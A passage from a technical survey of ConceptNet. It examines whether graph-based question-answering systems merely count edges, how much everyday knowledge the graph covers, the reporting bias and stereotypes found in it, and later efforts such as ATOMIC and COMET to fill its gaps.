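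The language model might give "bowl" 1.4 and "cat" 1.0, because bowls and milk often occur together in text. The totals would then be at most 1.48 for "bowl" and at least 1.66 for "cat", so the count would correct the language model's mistake.

But the counter has no information about which pet or drink is involved. A false edge (cat, IsA, milk) would add between 0.31 and 0.35, almost the same as the 0.35 that the true Desires edge adds. And if the question were "Which pet does not like milk?", "cat" would get the same bonus.

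Whether counting edges is reasoning depends partly on how reasoning is defined. An edge between *cat* and *milk* does record something that people know, and an option with many such edges is often the better one. But the counter can't check that the edges answer the question. Wang and colleagues suggest that the larger graph networks were doing little more than counting. The similar scores support them, though two systems can reach the same accuracy in different ways. They add that the counter's correct answers overlap more with those of QA-GNN and MHGRN than with those of RoBERTa alone. However, QA-GNN and MHGRN are also more accurate than RoBERTa, and more accurate systems share more correct answers in any case.

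Many of the edges with the highest published soft counts do little to help the program choose an answer, although Wang and colleagues describe a higher count as a sign that the edge matters more. Twenty of the 30 highest counts, including the top nine, belong to edges between two question concepts. These concepts are nearly the same for all five options, so the edges add about the same amount to each option's score and cancel out when the program compares them. In the example, an edge between *pet* and *milk* would raise the scores of "cat" and "bowl" equally. Only eight of the 30 involve an answer concept, and their relations include IsA, HasProperty and Desires.

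### Relation paths without the concepts

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Great Truths are Always Simple*, reached a similar result from a different analysis of QA-GNN. The graph network alone answered at most 60% of the CommonsenseQA validation questions correctly, while the language model alone answered at least 70%. The text may have contributed even to the graph network's score, because QA-GNN starts its question node with the language model's vector.

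Next they removed the language model and weakened the graph network in two ways. Reducing each concept's vector to a single number did not hurt accuracy, but randomly removing a large share of the edges clearly did.

Their own system, SAFE, lists the paths of up to two edges between a question concept and an answer concept. It then discards the concepts' names and keeps only the relations and each concept's role. For instance, the path from *child* to *classroom* to *schoolroom* becomes "question concept, AtLocation, other concept, RelatedTo, answer concept". A small network gives each kind of path $p$ a value $x_p$, and the system adds these up according to how often each kind occurs, $f_p$:

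$$x = \sum_p x_p\, f_p$$

The result is rescaled and combined with the language model's score. In Jiang and colleagues' examples, paths through Causes and CapableOf have high values and paths through RelatedTo have low ones. This makes sense, since a specific relation is better evidence than a vague one.

SAFE, with 4,700 parameters, got 74.03% on the in-house test, close to the soft counter. Its advantage over larger graph networks was greatest when training data was scarce. With a tenth of the training questions, RoBERTa alone got 42.84%, QA-GNN 37.77% and SAFE 56.51%. A network with millions of parameters can easily overfit a small sample, and SAFE has too few parameters for that.

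### How much the invented option could explain

A program could also spot the invented option in a CommonsenseQA question by counting edges. The last column of the table was not measured in an experiment but calculated from RoBERTa's scores, using the rough formula given earlier for that leak, $4a/(3+a)$.

| Share of training questions | RoBERTa-large alone | SAFE | RoBERTa if it could rule out the invented option |
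|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 29.7% | 36.5% | 36.0% |
| 10% | 42.8% | 56.5% | 50.0% |
| 20% | 58.5% | 65.2% | 65.2% |
| 50% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 72.2% |
| 80% | 68.5% | 73.2% | 74.3% |
| 100% | 68.7% | 74.0% | 74.5% |

The last two columns differ by at most 1.5 points in every row except the second. The soft counter's 74.48% is also almost identical to the 74.5% in the bottom row. The leak is therefore large enough to account for nearly all of the counters' gain on the full data, though this doesn't prove that they gained by spotting the invented option.

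Some evidence suggests that the leak is not the full explanation. With 10% of the training questions, SAFE scores 6.5 points above what the leak allows, so it must have used something else there. AtLocation was also the seed relation for almost half of the questions, so a counter that relied on spotting the option without a seed edge should give AtLocation edges high counts. But AtLocation edges between question and answer concepts don't make the top 30 in the published list of soft counts. Wang and colleagues don't specify which dataset that counter was trained on, and if it was OpenBookQA, this second objection disappears. A direct test would remove the invented option from every question and compare RoBERTa with and without the counter on the remaining four.

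OpenBookQA does not have this leak, because its writers did not take its answer options from ConceptNet, and the counters improved accuracy there too. The soft counter raised RoBERTa-large from 64.80% to 70.33%. When the language model also received science facts as text, the soft counter raised accuracy from 78.40% to 86.67%, and SAFE raised it to 87.13%. Both beat GreaseLM's 84.8%. These results are the best evidence for the view that edge counts carry real information about which answer fits.

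However, the gain depended heavily on the language model. With BERT-large, SAFE added 0.2 points on OpenBookQA, and MHGRN lowered the score from 59.00% to 46.20%. Raman and colleagues reported 68.00% for MHGRN on the same 500 questions with the smaller BERT-base, nearly 22 points more. The two teams must have trained their systems very differently, or one of them misdescribed its set-up. The difference between their scores is about two and a half times SAFE's best gain on OpenBookQA, 8.7 points, which makes it hard to tell from the deletion result how much the graph's edges contribute on that test.

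## How much everyday knowledge the graph leaves out

ConceptNet can help with a question only if it contains a fact that bears on the answer. The experiments with corrupted and simplified graphs tested how systems use the facts in the graph. But a gain can also be small simply because the needed fact is missing. Either nobody entered it or ConceptNet's format has no way to record it.

### Three measures of coverage

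Speer and Havasi (2012) introduced the current generation of the graph in *Representing General Relational Knowledge in ConceptNet 5* and evaluated both its coverage and its accuracy. "Coverage" may refer to any of three measures. Entry accuracy is the share of a graph's triples that people judge true. Recall is the share of the everyday facts people name that the graph contains. Task coverage is the share of a test's questions for which the graph holds a fact that helps to choose the answer.

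Suppose a tiny graph has two triples, (umbrella, UsedFor, keep off rain) and (umbrella, AtLocation, closet). Both are true, so its entry accuracy is 100%. Now suppose a group of people list 20 facts about umbrellas, including those two and others such as that wind can turn an umbrella inside out and that people leave them on trains. The graph contains two of the 20, so its recall is 10%. Adding the other 18 facts along with 100 false ones would raise recall to 100% but lower entry accuracy to about 17%.

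Task coverage depends on the test. The two triples are enough to answer a question about which of five objects to take out in the rain, but they don't help with a question about how an umbrella broke. A fact also has to distinguish the right option from the others. If a question asks where someone keeps an umbrella, and the graph links umbrellas to both "closet" and "car", the edge to "closet" isn't enough to choose between them. CommonsenseQA has this difficulty by design, since four of the five options in each question have the same relation to the source concept.

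### A full cup in a bag

Most people would immediately answer no to the question "Can I put a full cup of coffee in my bag?", but that answer rests on quite a few facts. For each fact, the table gives the closest triple that ConceptNet's relations allow.

| Fact | Closest triple | What the triple loses |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee is a liquid | (coffee, IsA, liquid) | Nothing |
| People carry things in bags | (bag, UsedFor, carry things) | Nothing |
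| A cup is small enough for most bags | None | The sizes of both objects |
| Most cups are open at the top, but travel mugs have lids | (cup, HasProperty, open) | "Most", and the exception |
| A bag swings and tips as its owner walks | (carry bag, Causes, bag tips) | How often and how far |
| If an open cup tips, the drink runs out | (tip cup, Causes, spill) | The condition that the cup is open |
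| A full cup spills at a slight tilt, and a nearly empty one may not | None | The amount of coffee |
| Spilled coffee ruins papers and phones but not keys | (spill coffee, Causes, damage) | Which things it damages |

These triples show what the format could hold, and ConceptNet may not contain all of them. The two facts that fit without loss, that bags are for carrying things and that a cup is a thing, support the wrong answer. The reasons for answering no are in the lower rows, where the triples leave out the conditions and amounts that matter.

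### What three slots can hold

In *Advanced Semantics for Commonsense Knowledge Extraction*, Nguyen, Razniewski and Weikum (2020) criticise ConceptNet and similar graphs because their triples have no slot for when or where a fact holds. Many everyday facts hold only at certain times or places. Elephants, for example, bathe in rivers only during the day and scare away lions only in Africa. A contributor who wants to include such a limit has to write it into one of the triple's phrases.

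ConceptNet's contributors sometimes use a condition as the start concept, as in (having no food, CausesDesire, go to a store). A program then has to match the words of a question to this exact phrase, and a question about an empty refrigerator probably won't match it. Phrases with more conditions will match fewer questions.

Long phrases also hide how facts relate. Nguyen and colleagues give the examples that buses transport people, bring children to school, carry passengers, and drop visitors at the zoo on the weekend. The first and third mean the same thing, and the second is a special case of the first, but a graph of triples stores four unrelated strings. The start concept, by contrast, is usually a single noun, which can be too general. Diesel and electric cars pollute by different amounts, so a triple linking "car" to pollution can be right for one and wrong for the other.

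A triple also does not record how likely a fact is. ConceptNet lists trees, gardens and the Bible as places to find snakes, with similar weights. All three are true in some sense, but the weight reflects how many people or sources support an entry, not how often anyone finds a snake there.

Order in time is easier to represent, because ConceptNet has relations for the first step of an activity, the last step, and anything that has to happen beforehand. The steps in between are all recorded as subevents, so a program can put them in order only if someone has also entered prerequisite edges among them. ConceptNet also has relations for negative statements, but few contributors have used them.

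Nguyen and colleagues built their graph, Ascent, by extracting statements from web pages and attaching facets to the triples. The eight types of facet include time, place, degree, cause and purpose. For example, the sentence "Lynx are active during evening and early morning" becomes one statement with two time facets. Ascent has about 8.6 million statements and 4.4 million facets. Its successor, Ascent++, is more heavily filtered and has about 2.1 million statements and 2.3 million facets.

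*Refined Commonsense Knowledge from Large-Scale Web Contents* (2021), the Ascent++ paper, tested its facets, the conditions recorded with each statement, on a sample of 300 statements. A human judge rated 70% of the top facets correct, compared with 62% for text that the language model GPT-2 wrote in their place. In a second test, a program had to pick its answers out of statements from the graph, and people scored the answers from 0 to 3 for correctness. Adding facets raised the average score from 1.94 to 2.12. When GPT-3 read the statements and wrote its own answers, adding facets lowered the average from 2.32 to 2.26. Facets therefore seem to help a little when the answer has to come from the graph.

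### Where the edges are

ConceptNet uses the relations that it does have very unevenly. Ilievski, Oltramari and colleagues (2021), in *Dimensions of Commonsense Knowledge*, sorted the relations of 20 knowledge sources into 13 groups, which they call dimensions. They then counted the edges of each kind in seven of the sources. ConceptNet had about 3.4 million edges:

| Kind of knowledge | ConceptNet edges | Share |
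|---|---|---|
| Vague association or context, mostly RelatedTo | 1,969,000 | 57.7% |
| Word forms and origins | 704,000 | 20.6% |
| Similar meaning | 255,000 | 7.5% |
| Categories | 244,000 | 7.2% |
| Events: causes, steps and prerequisites | 71,000 | 2.1% |
| Uses and abilities | 69,000 | 2.0% |
| Places | 28,000 | 0.8% |
| Opposites and distinctions | 22,000 | 0.6% |
| Wants and goals | 20,000 | 0.6% |
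| Parts and materials | 19,000 | 0.6% |
| Qualities | 9,000 | 0.3% |
| How things come to exist | 300 | 0.01% |
| Comparisons | 0 | 0% |

The project's founders had in mind facts about events, uses, places, wants, parts, qualities and creation. These make up about 216,000 of ConceptNet's edges, or 6% of the total. Only about 9,000 edges describe what things are like, and they have to cover the colour, taste, weight, temperature and texture of everything.

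The only source with comparisons was WebChild, a graph extracted automatically from books and image tags. It records, for example, that a lion is larger than a hyena and a car is faster than a bike. Its 813,000 comparisons would help in comparing the sizes of a cup and a bag, but Ilievski and colleagues warn that WebChild has many duplicates and errors.

Researchers also checked how many edges ConceptNet shares with the everyday part of Wikidata, a volunteer-edited database of facts. If each collection held most of what people know about the uses of objects, the two should overlap a lot. Of Wikidata's roughly 2,000 edges about uses, ConceptNet had 14. This count is too low because it only includes edges whose items have the same labels in both graphs, so "platter" and "serving plate" would not match. Even so, such a small overlap suggests that each collection contains a small part of what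 people know about the uses of objects.

The scarce kinds of knowledge seem useful. Ilievski and colleagues turned triples from five sources into three-option multiple-choice questions and trained RoBERTa-large on one kind of knowledge at a time. They then tested it on CommonsenseQA without training it on that dataset. It scored 45.0% with no added training, 49.9% after training on word forms, and 65.7% after training on qualities.

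RoBERTa already answered 90.1% of the three-option questions about word forms correctly, so it had little left to learn about them. It answered 45.5% of the questions about qualities correctly, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. However, most of the edges about qualities came from another graph, ATOMIC, which describes everyday events and the people involved in them. The experiment is therefore evidence that a model benefits from this kind of knowledge, but it doesn't show that ConceptNet's 9,000 edges would be enough.

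### Recall against what people list

To measure recall, researchers need a list of everyday facts that doesn't come from the graph. Romero, Razniewski and colleagues (2019) collected one from crowd workers in *Commonsense Properties from Query Logs and Question Answering Forums*. For each of 50 animals and 50 occupations, six workers each completed four sentences, such as "elephants ...", as spontaneously as possible, which gave 2,400 sentences.

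They used the sentences to compare ConceptNet with their own graph, Quasimodo. After removing categories, word information and RelatedTo, they counted about 214,600 English triples in ConceptNet, close to the 216,000 calculated from Ilievski and colleagues' table. That is about five triples per concept. ConceptNet has more for the most popular concepts, averaging 37 for each of the 50 animals and 30 for each of the 50 occupations, but Quasimodo averages about 790 per animal and 360 per occupation.

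The strict version of the test looked for a triple whose relation and end concept both appeared in the worker's sentence, and measured how many words overlapped. The relaxed version let the relation and the end concept come from different triples. Quasimodo scored much higher than ConceptNet on both, even when each graph was limited to its five highest-ranked triples per concept.

Matching words in this way probably favours Quasimodo. ConceptNet has 19 relations in this comparison, each with a fixed wording, while Quasimodo has about 78,600, taken from people's phrasing online. If a worker wrote that elephants "roam the savanna", the phrase might match a Quasimodo relation, whereas a ConceptNet triple with AtLocation would match only on the word "savanna". When Nguyen and colleagues reused the 2,400 sentences and limited each graph to its ten highest-ranked triples per concept, ConceptNet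 came first on the relaxed version. So the first things volunteers wrote about an animal tend to be things other people would also mention.

*Refined Commonsense Knowledge from Large-Scale Web Contents* reports both entry accuracy and recall. For entry accuracy, crowd workers rated random triples about 200 well-known concepts, and the majority of three raters decided whether a triple was true. Recall was measured against 22,600 sentences in which people had listed properties of 638 concepts, about 35 per concept. A program converted every sentence and triple into a vector and matched each sentence to its closest triple. The sentence counted as found if the similarity reached a threshold, which was 1.0 for identical wording and 0.96 for a close paraphrase.

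| Graph | Source of its facts | Triples | Entry accuracy | Recall, close paraphrase | Recall, identical wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptNet | Mostly volunteers | 0.5 million | 96.0% | 5.5% | 1.1% |
| TupleKB | Web searches on school science | 0.3 million | 92.0% | 4.3% | 0.6% |
| Ascent++ | Web pages, heavily filtered | 2.0 million | 88.4% | 17.5% | 8.0% |
| Ascent | Web searches | 8.6 million | 79.2% | 17.1% | 5.8% |
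| Quasimodo | Questions typed into search engines and forums | 6.3 million | 67.8% | 21.9% | 10.9% |
| TransOMCS | Automatic patterns over parsed text | 18.5 million | 51.4% | 19.7% | 9.1% |

ConceptNet has the highest entry accuracy of the graphs but nearly the lowest recall. Counting close paraphrases as matches, it covered about 1,240 of the 22,600 sentences, or 5.5%. Limiting every graph to its 100 best triples per concept lowered ConceptNet's recall only to 5.3% but halved Quasimodo's. ConceptNet seldom has more than 100 triples for a concept, so its low recall comes from missing entries, which better ranking would not fix.

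Both ConceptNet figures need some adjustment. A triple passed as true if raters judged it "sometimes or likely" true, which would probably let in (doctor, AtLocation, golf course), one of ConceptNet's entries. The sample also covered only prominent concepts. For the less popular parts of the graph, the 2002 study of the volunteers' raw sentences, in which judges found three quarters largely true, may give a better estimate.

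The recall figures are probably too low. None of the graphs found more than about a fifth of what people listed, which suggests that a similarity threshold of 0.96 is strict. The comparison between graphs is more reliable, and there Ascent++ found about three times as much as ConceptNet. It still calls for some caution, because people building a rival to ConceptNet ran all of these tests. Razniewski and Weikum worked on both Quasimodo and Ascent.

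### Recall against explanations of stories

Properties of objects are only one part of everyday knowledge. *GLUCOSE* (2020) tests another, why things happen in stories. It asked crowd workers to explain five-sentence children's stories one sentence at a time, along ten lines such as what event led to it, what feeling motivated it, what location made it possible and what followed from it. They wrote each explanation twice, once about the story and once as a general rule. For a story in which Karen makes a pan of lasagna, a worker explained that she is in the kitchen and gave the rule that being in a kitchen enables someone to prepare a dish. The 371 workers wrote about 335,000 such pairs for 4,881 stories.

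The team then looked for the general rules in ConceptNet. They matched each of the ten lines of explanation to the nearest relations, which were Causes, HasSubevent and HasPrerequisite for events that led to or followed from the sentence. They searched for triples with similar main verbs and kept those that shared more than half of their words with the rule. ConceptNet had a match for 1.2% of the rules about earlier events, 1.9% of those about later events and 0.3% of those about motives. It had none for the other seven. ATOMIC did better because its subject is events, but its highest figure was only 7.8%.

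GLUCOSE presents these numbers as a ceiling because the matching was lenient. It was lenient about verbs, but it also required triples to share half the words, which would reject a triple that gives the same fact in different words. The true overlap, though small, could therefore be somewhat higher.

ConceptNet leaves out some everyday knowledge partly because of its format. One GLUCOSE rule is that if a person makes some food, the same person eats it, and the rule uses labels like "Someone A" and "Something A" to keep track of who and what. The triple (make food, Causes, eat) has no such labels, so it cannot distinguish a cook who eats the dinner from one who serves it to guests. Understanding a story about a restaurant would depend on that distinction.

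### Questions that the graph did not seed

Low recall can do little harm if the missing facts seldom come up, but there are few direct counts of how often the graph contains the facts a task needs. The nearest figure comes from RiddleSense, where a single edge joins the question to the right answer in roughly 30% of riddles. This figure still overstates coverage, because the edge helps only if no such edge joins the question to a wrong option.

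Romero and colleagues tested the graph's coverage indirectly. A program collected all the triples that mention words in a question, did the same for each answer option, and counted the overlap between the two sets. A simple classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into classes, then used these counts to choose an answer. It had no language model, so almost all of its accuracy above chance had to come from the graph or from crude features such as the number of words.

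| Question set | Test questions | Random guessing | With ConceptNet | With Quasimodo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 21.0% | 29.9% | 26.1% |
| Elementary-school science | 541 | 25.5% | 28.5% | 38.4% |
| Middle-school science | 679 | 23.7% | 26.4% | 34.8% |
| TriviaQA | 452 | 25.9% | 24.4% | 28.1% |
| Indian exam practice (Examveda) | 765 | 25.4% | 27.3% | 32.6% |

On CommonsenseQA, whose questions workers wrote from ConceptNet, using the graph beat guessing by 8.9 points. On the other four question sets, the results ranged from 1.5 points below guessing to 3.0 points above it. With this many questions, chance alone moves a score by three or four points, so none of those four results is clearly better than guessing.

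The comparison puts ConceptNet at a disadvantage in two ways. The classifier trained on 9,741 CommonsenseQA questions but only 600 to 1,200 of each other kind, and the trivia and exam questions mostly require facts that aren't common sense. The elementary-school science questions are the fairest of the four tests, and on them Quasimodo gained about 13 points while ConceptNet gained three. ConceptNet's advantage on CommonsenseQA may also come partly from the invented option, which often has fewer edges to the question than the other options do.

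ConceptNet does much better in another experiment in the Ascent++ paper. RoBERTa had to fill in a missing word in 19,600 sentences such as "Elephants eat ___", which came from the same lists of properties as the recall test. Without help, its first guess was right 8.1% of the time. Adding the five most similar ConceptNet triples after the sentence raised this to 14.4%, the best result for any graph and slightly above the 13.3% for Ascent++. ConceptNet contains only one in twenty of the listed facts by the paraphrase measure, yet it nearly doubled the model's score on sentences made from those facts. Probably the matching in the recall test missed many of the relevant triples, and a triple that is merely close to the fact, such as one about trees, is often enough to prompt the right word. Strict recall therefore underestimates how much the graph can help a model that can use such hints.

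### Reporting bias

Some of these gaps follow from what people choose to write down. Romero and colleagues point out that everyday properties are so mundane that people rarely express them. Hardly anyone writes that countries have weather and people don't, but a program that reads "Jordan weather forecast" needs that fact to tell the country from the basketball player. People also write a lot about what is unusual. This mismatch between how often something happens and how often people mention it is called reporting bias, a term that goes back to a 2013 paper by Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme.

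Speakers skip what their listeners know, as Grice observed, so a program that counts mentions will miss much everyday knowledge. It will also overrate the sensational. Nguyen and colleagues found that a search engine completed "snakes eat" with "themselves" and "children". A program that took such completions at face value would learn little about what snakes usually eat.

Quasimodo gathers facts that people rarely state from the questions they ask. People don't announce that dogs bark, but they do ask why dogs bark, which assumes that they do. To build Quasimodo, researchers typed openings such as "why do cats" into Google and Bing, recorded the suggested completions, and collected 11.6 million questions. These supplied many ordinary facts, but also whatever people find puzzling or funny, which is probably one reason raters accepted only about two thirds of Quasimodo's triples.

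Open Mind Common Sense was founded on the idea that asking volunteers to state the obvious would remove the bias, and this partly worked. Raters in the Ascent++ study also judged whether they would mention a fact if they had two minutes to explain the concept to a child. ConceptNet's top entries passed 79% of the time, the highest share of any graph. But people explaining elephants to a child would mention what makes elephants interesting. Volunteers filling in a blank also try to be clever, so ConceptNet lists "not taking the subway" as a use for buses. Almost nobody mentions that an elephant doesn't fit through a front door or that coffee stays in a cup only while the cup is upright.

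The recall tests share this weakness. They compare the graph with lists that people wrote from memory, which also leave out whatever is too obvious to mention. A graph could score 100% against such a list and still lack most of the facts in the cup question. Nobody has measured how much everyday knowledge the lists omit, and it is hard to see how anyone could by asking people for lists.

The old argument that collecting everyday knowledge takes volunteers rather than text has not held up well for the facts that people list. Ascent++ took its statements from 365 million English web pages, without volunteers, and found about three times as many of the listed properties as ConceptNet did. Its entries were somewhat less accurate, at 88% against ConceptNet's 96%.

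### Stereotypes and uneven entries

Volunteers also typed in their opinions. In *Lawyers are Dishonest?*, Mehrabi, Zhou and colleagues (2021) looked for statements in ConceptNet 5.7 that present a social group as good or bad. They collected over 100,000 triples containing one of 329 words for groups, covering nationalities and origins, genders, religions and professions. These included (lawyer, RelatedTo, dishonest) and (church, UsedFor, brain washing).

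Researchers turned each ConceptNet triple into a sentence, hid the name of the group of people it described, and ran two programs on the result. One rated the sentiment of the words, and the other rated regard, meaning how the sentence presents the people it is about. The sentiment program marked 4.5% of the sentences (about 4,600) as positive or negative, and the regard program marked 3.4%. The rates were far higher in GenericsKB, a collection of general sentences from websites, at 36.5% for sentiment and 38.6% for regard.

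The average is low, but groups differ widely. For some words, up to 17% of the sentences were negative by the regard measure, and for others up to 30% were positive by sentiment. "Politician" leaned negative and "CEO" positive, while "psychologist" had many negative and many positive sentences. Mehrabi and colleagues cite "muslim" as a case of extreme prejudice in the religion category. The number of triples per group also varied widely, so a program that looks up two professions may find many triples about one and almost none about the other.

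Crowd workers labelled 3,000 of the ConceptNet sentences, and their labels matched the sentiment program's 83% of the time and the regard program's 75% of the time. Judging by the published error rates, the regard program flagged about twice as many prejudiced sentences as people did, while the sentiment program flagged about half as many. The workers also agreed only moderately with one another. ConceptNet certainly contains stereotypes, but the programs' percentages give only a rough idea of how common they are.

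Checking entries for accuracy does not catch this problem. RelatedTo means only that two concepts have some connection, and people do connect lawyers with dishonesty, so a rater could fairly accept the triple. But the triple has no way to record that this is a common prejudice and not a fact about lawyers. The harm comes from losing the context, as with the slurs imported from Wiktionary without their warning labels.

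Mehrabi and colleagues removed the flagged triples and retrained COMET, the language model that Bosselut and colleagues had fine-tuned to write new triples. Filtering made COMET's output less biased, but people rated the quality of its triples lower.

Coverage varies even more between languages than between social groups. Most of the graph's edges come from Wiktionary and record how words translate, not what people do with the things those words name. Everyday facts are so sparse in some languages that mCSQA had to leave out Spanish, which has hundreds of millions of speakers.

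### The 2025 proposal for a new knowledge resource

In 2025, more than 50 researchers met at a workshop at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence to discuss what should come next. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025), written by 32 of them, credits ConceptNet with linking general concepts, where Wikidata and Google's knowledge graph mostly describe particular people and places. But it calls ConceptNet's triples "awkward, or insufficiently expressive" for general knowledge.

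Other resources have different limits. Cyc can express far more than triples can, but its owners restrict access, and the free version contains only a small part of it. Language models hold an enormous amount of knowledge, but there is no guarantee about when they will use it correctly. Chaudhri and colleagues use medicine to show what triples miss. A drug may raise or lower the activity of a gene depending on the context, and much medical knowledge is uncertain.

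They want a body of knowledge that people can inspect and check, open to everyone like a public utility. Each item should come with its source, whether text, image or video, and the context in which it applies, since most knowledge is not true everywhere. They would write it in languages more expressive than Wikidata's. Their suggestions include logic programming, methods for uncertainty and causes, and Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The knowledge would come in modules that an engineer could install as easily as a Python library.

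This would fix much of what is wrong with the cup example, because a rule in such a language can include the condition that the cup is open and a quantity for how full it is. But it would also bring back an old difficulty. Singh turned down Cyc's formal language because casual visitors would not learn it, and ConceptNet grew to its size because anyone could fill in a blank. Chaudhri and colleagues propose that language models could draw out what a contributor knows and translate it into the formal language, while human experts check the output. If that works, the trade-off between an expressive format and a large number of contributors mostly disappears, and the burden shifts to the experts.

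Collecting knowledge through a chatbot would not by itself solve reporting bias, because a contributor who never thinks to mention that coffee runs out of a tipped cup will not mention it to a chatbot either, unless prompted. A language model that interviews people could prompt them for such facts. This may be the most promising part of the plan for everyday knowledge, although the proposal focuses more on science, robots and fact-checking.

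Some of the case for curated knowledge is out of date. Chaudhri and colleagues write that people easily beat chatbots at basic arithmetic because people learn rules, which is no longer a good example. Their point about testing holds up better. They cite the Winograd schema challenge, in which a program has to work out what a pronoun refers to. Its designers expected this to require common sense, but programs came to do well without the explicit common sense it was meant to test. Chaudhri and colleagues therefore recommend tests that examine the reasoning steps and individual pieces of knowledge behind an answer. For a system that uses ConceptNet, such a test would measure how often the graph held the fact that decided the answer, a figure missing for nearly every question set.

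## Larger graphs and models that write new entries

Researchers have used software to fill ConceptNet's gaps since at least 2008. They have trained programs to judge missing triples and later to write them, paid workers to describe everyday events, and merged existing graphs. Nearly all these projects produced more triples, but few added the kinds of knowledge ConceptNet lacks, such as conditions, amounts and the order of steps.

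### Scoring triples that nobody entered

Knowledge-base completion means predicting which of a graph's missing triples are true. Most research on it used graphs such as Freebase, a database of specific people, places and things, where both ends of a triple come from a fixed list. A ConceptNet concept can be any phrase, so a program may search for a fact using a phrase that no volunteer entered. For example, ConceptNet has several triples about "soak in hotspring", including one that ends in "get pruny skin", but a search for "bathe in a hot spring" would miss them.

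AnalogySpace, a method from 2008, could score only pairs of phrases from its training data. In 2016, Li, Taheri and colleagues, in *Commonsense Knowledge Base Completion*, trained neural networks to score any triple, including one whose phrases are not in the graph. The simplest form of one of their models is

$$\text{score}(t_1, R, t_2) = v_1^{\top} M_R\, v_2$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the averages of the word vectors in the two phrases and $M_R$ is a table of learned numbers for the relation $R$. Unlike retrofitting, this formula can give the same two phrases different scores under different relations. In a demonstration on the website of TTIC, the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, the model rates "drive fast" and "accident" at 0.99 for Causes and 0.25 for HasPrerequisite. It also gives HasSubevent 0.99, although an accident is not normally a step in driving fast.

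Li and colleagues trained their models on 100,000 triples from the volunteers' part of ConceptNet. They tested them on the 1,200 triples with the highest weights and 1,200 false triples, each made by replacing one part of a true triple with the same part of another. The models had to tell the true triples from the false ones. One person who did the same task on a sample of 100 was 95% accurate.

### How many test triples were rewordings

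Jastrzębski, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018), in *Commonsense mining as knowledge base completion?*, examined what a high score on this test meant. A program trained on (fish, AtLocation, in water) can accept (fish, AtLocation, water) because the two are almost identical, but accepting (fish, CapableOf, swimming) would take something closer to an inference. They therefore measured each triple's novelty, which is its distance from the closest triple in the training data.

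For each test triple, a program found the five nearest training triples, and people put the test triple into one of five categories according to its closest match:

| Closest match in the training data | Li and colleagues' test | Random ConceptNet triples | Triples extracted from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same relation, minor rewording | 65% | 21% | 14% |
| Different relation, minor rewording | 22% | 10% | 5% |
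| Same relation, related word | 4% | 16% | 17% |
| Different relation, related word | 4% | 3% | 8% |
| Nothing directly related | 2% | 29% | 44% |

The columns don't add up to 100% because the raters set aside false triples and those that weren't common sense. About 87% of the true triples in Li and colleagues' test were rewordings of training triples. For example, the test had (egg, IsA, food) and the training data had (egg, IsA, type of food). Choosing the triples with the highest weights probably raised this share, since the more volunteers enter a fact, the more ways they word it.

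Jastrzębski and colleagues also measured novelty automatically, as the distance between a test triple $a$ and a training triple $b$:

$$d(a,b) = \lVert h_a - h_b \rVert + \lVert t_a - t_b \rVert$$

Here $h$ and $t$ are the average word vectors of the start and end phrases. The formula ignores the relation, and it correlated only loosely with the human categories (0.22 to 0.47). Jastrzębski's team sorted the test triples into thirds by distance and scored each third by F1, which combines the share of accepted triples that are true with the share of true triples that the model accepts. Li and colleagues' neural network scored 0.950 on the nearest third and 0.720 on the farthest. A simpler model that Jastrzębski's team built fell less, from 0.922 to 0.821.

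Some of this fall may come from how the test was made. Swapping parts at random tends to produce a triple unlike anything in the training data, so the farthest third probably has more false triples, and F1 tends to fall when fewer of the triples are true. The result for a third model is harder to explain this way. That model compared each concept only with the relation, never with the other concept, and still scored 0.794 on the whole test, compared with 0.892 for the neural network. A program could therefore get much of the test right by learning that "food" is the sort of phrase that ends an IsA triple, without learning whether an egg is food.

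Li and colleagues had also used a model to rank 1.7 million candidate triples extracted from Wikipedia. Two students rated the top 100 on a five-point scale from nonsense to true, and the average was 2.04. The best of the newer models reached 2.61, so completion was not yet a reliable way to find new facts.

Claims of novelty depend heavily on how novelty is measured. *Commonsense Knowledge Mining from Term Definitions* (2021), which extracts triples from Wiktionary, reports that for nearly every relation, over 99% of its candidate triples are missing from English ConceptNet. But it counts a triple as new unless ConceptNet already contains the same triple, so a reworded version of an existing entry would usually count as new.

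### If-then entries about people

ConceptNet has few facts about why people do things and what happens next. Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2018) collected such facts in *ATOMIC*. They took 24,313 common event phrases from stories, books and lists of idioms, and replaced the people in them with labels such as PersonX and PersonY. Paid workers then answered questions about each event, such as what PersonX needed to do beforehand. Up to three workers answered each question, and each could give up to four answers.

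The resulting graph has 877,108 triples that use nine relations. In the relation names, "x" stands for PersonX and "o" for other people. The xNeed and xEffect examples below follow from "PersonX makes PersonY's coffee", and the rest follow from "PersonX pays PersonY a compliment".

| Relation | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| xIntent | Why PersonX does it | to be nice |
| xNeed | What PersonX has to do first | put the coffee in the filter |
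| xAttr | How PersonX comes across | caring |
| xReact | How PersonX feels | good |
| xWant | What PersonX wants to do next | chat with PersonY |
| xEffect | What happens to PersonX | gets thanked |
| oReact | How others feel | flattered |
| oWant | What others want to do next | return the compliment |
| oEffect | What happens to others | PersonY smiles |

This was a new kind of knowledge. The labels show who does what, as those in GLUCOSE do, so "PersonX breaks PersonX's arm" and "PersonX breaks PersonY's arm" are separate events with different consequences. Other workers checked a sample of the answers and accepted 86.2% of them.

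But ATOMIC is less connected than ConceptNet. Because workers wrote freely, only about 47,000 of its 310,000 phrases appear more than once, so a program can rarely step from one event to the next. Malaviya, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2019) report in *Commonsense Knowledge Base Completion with Structural and Semantic Context* that ATOMIC has about 18 times as many nodes as a standard Freebase test graph, with much sparser links. This makes ATOMIC hard to complete with methods that rely on a node's neighbours.

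### COMET: a language model that finishes triples

A scoring model can only judge a triple that something else has proposed. Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues (2019), in *COMET*, had a language model write the end of the triple itself. They started from OpenAI's first GPT model and fine-tuned it on triples written as text. The model reads the start phrase and the relation, such as "take a nap" and "causes", and writes the end, "have energy". Training makes the following sum as small as possible:

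$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t} \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

The sum covers only the words $x_t$ of the end phrase, and $x_{<t}$ is everything before $x_t$. Training pushes the model to give the correct end phrase a high probability.

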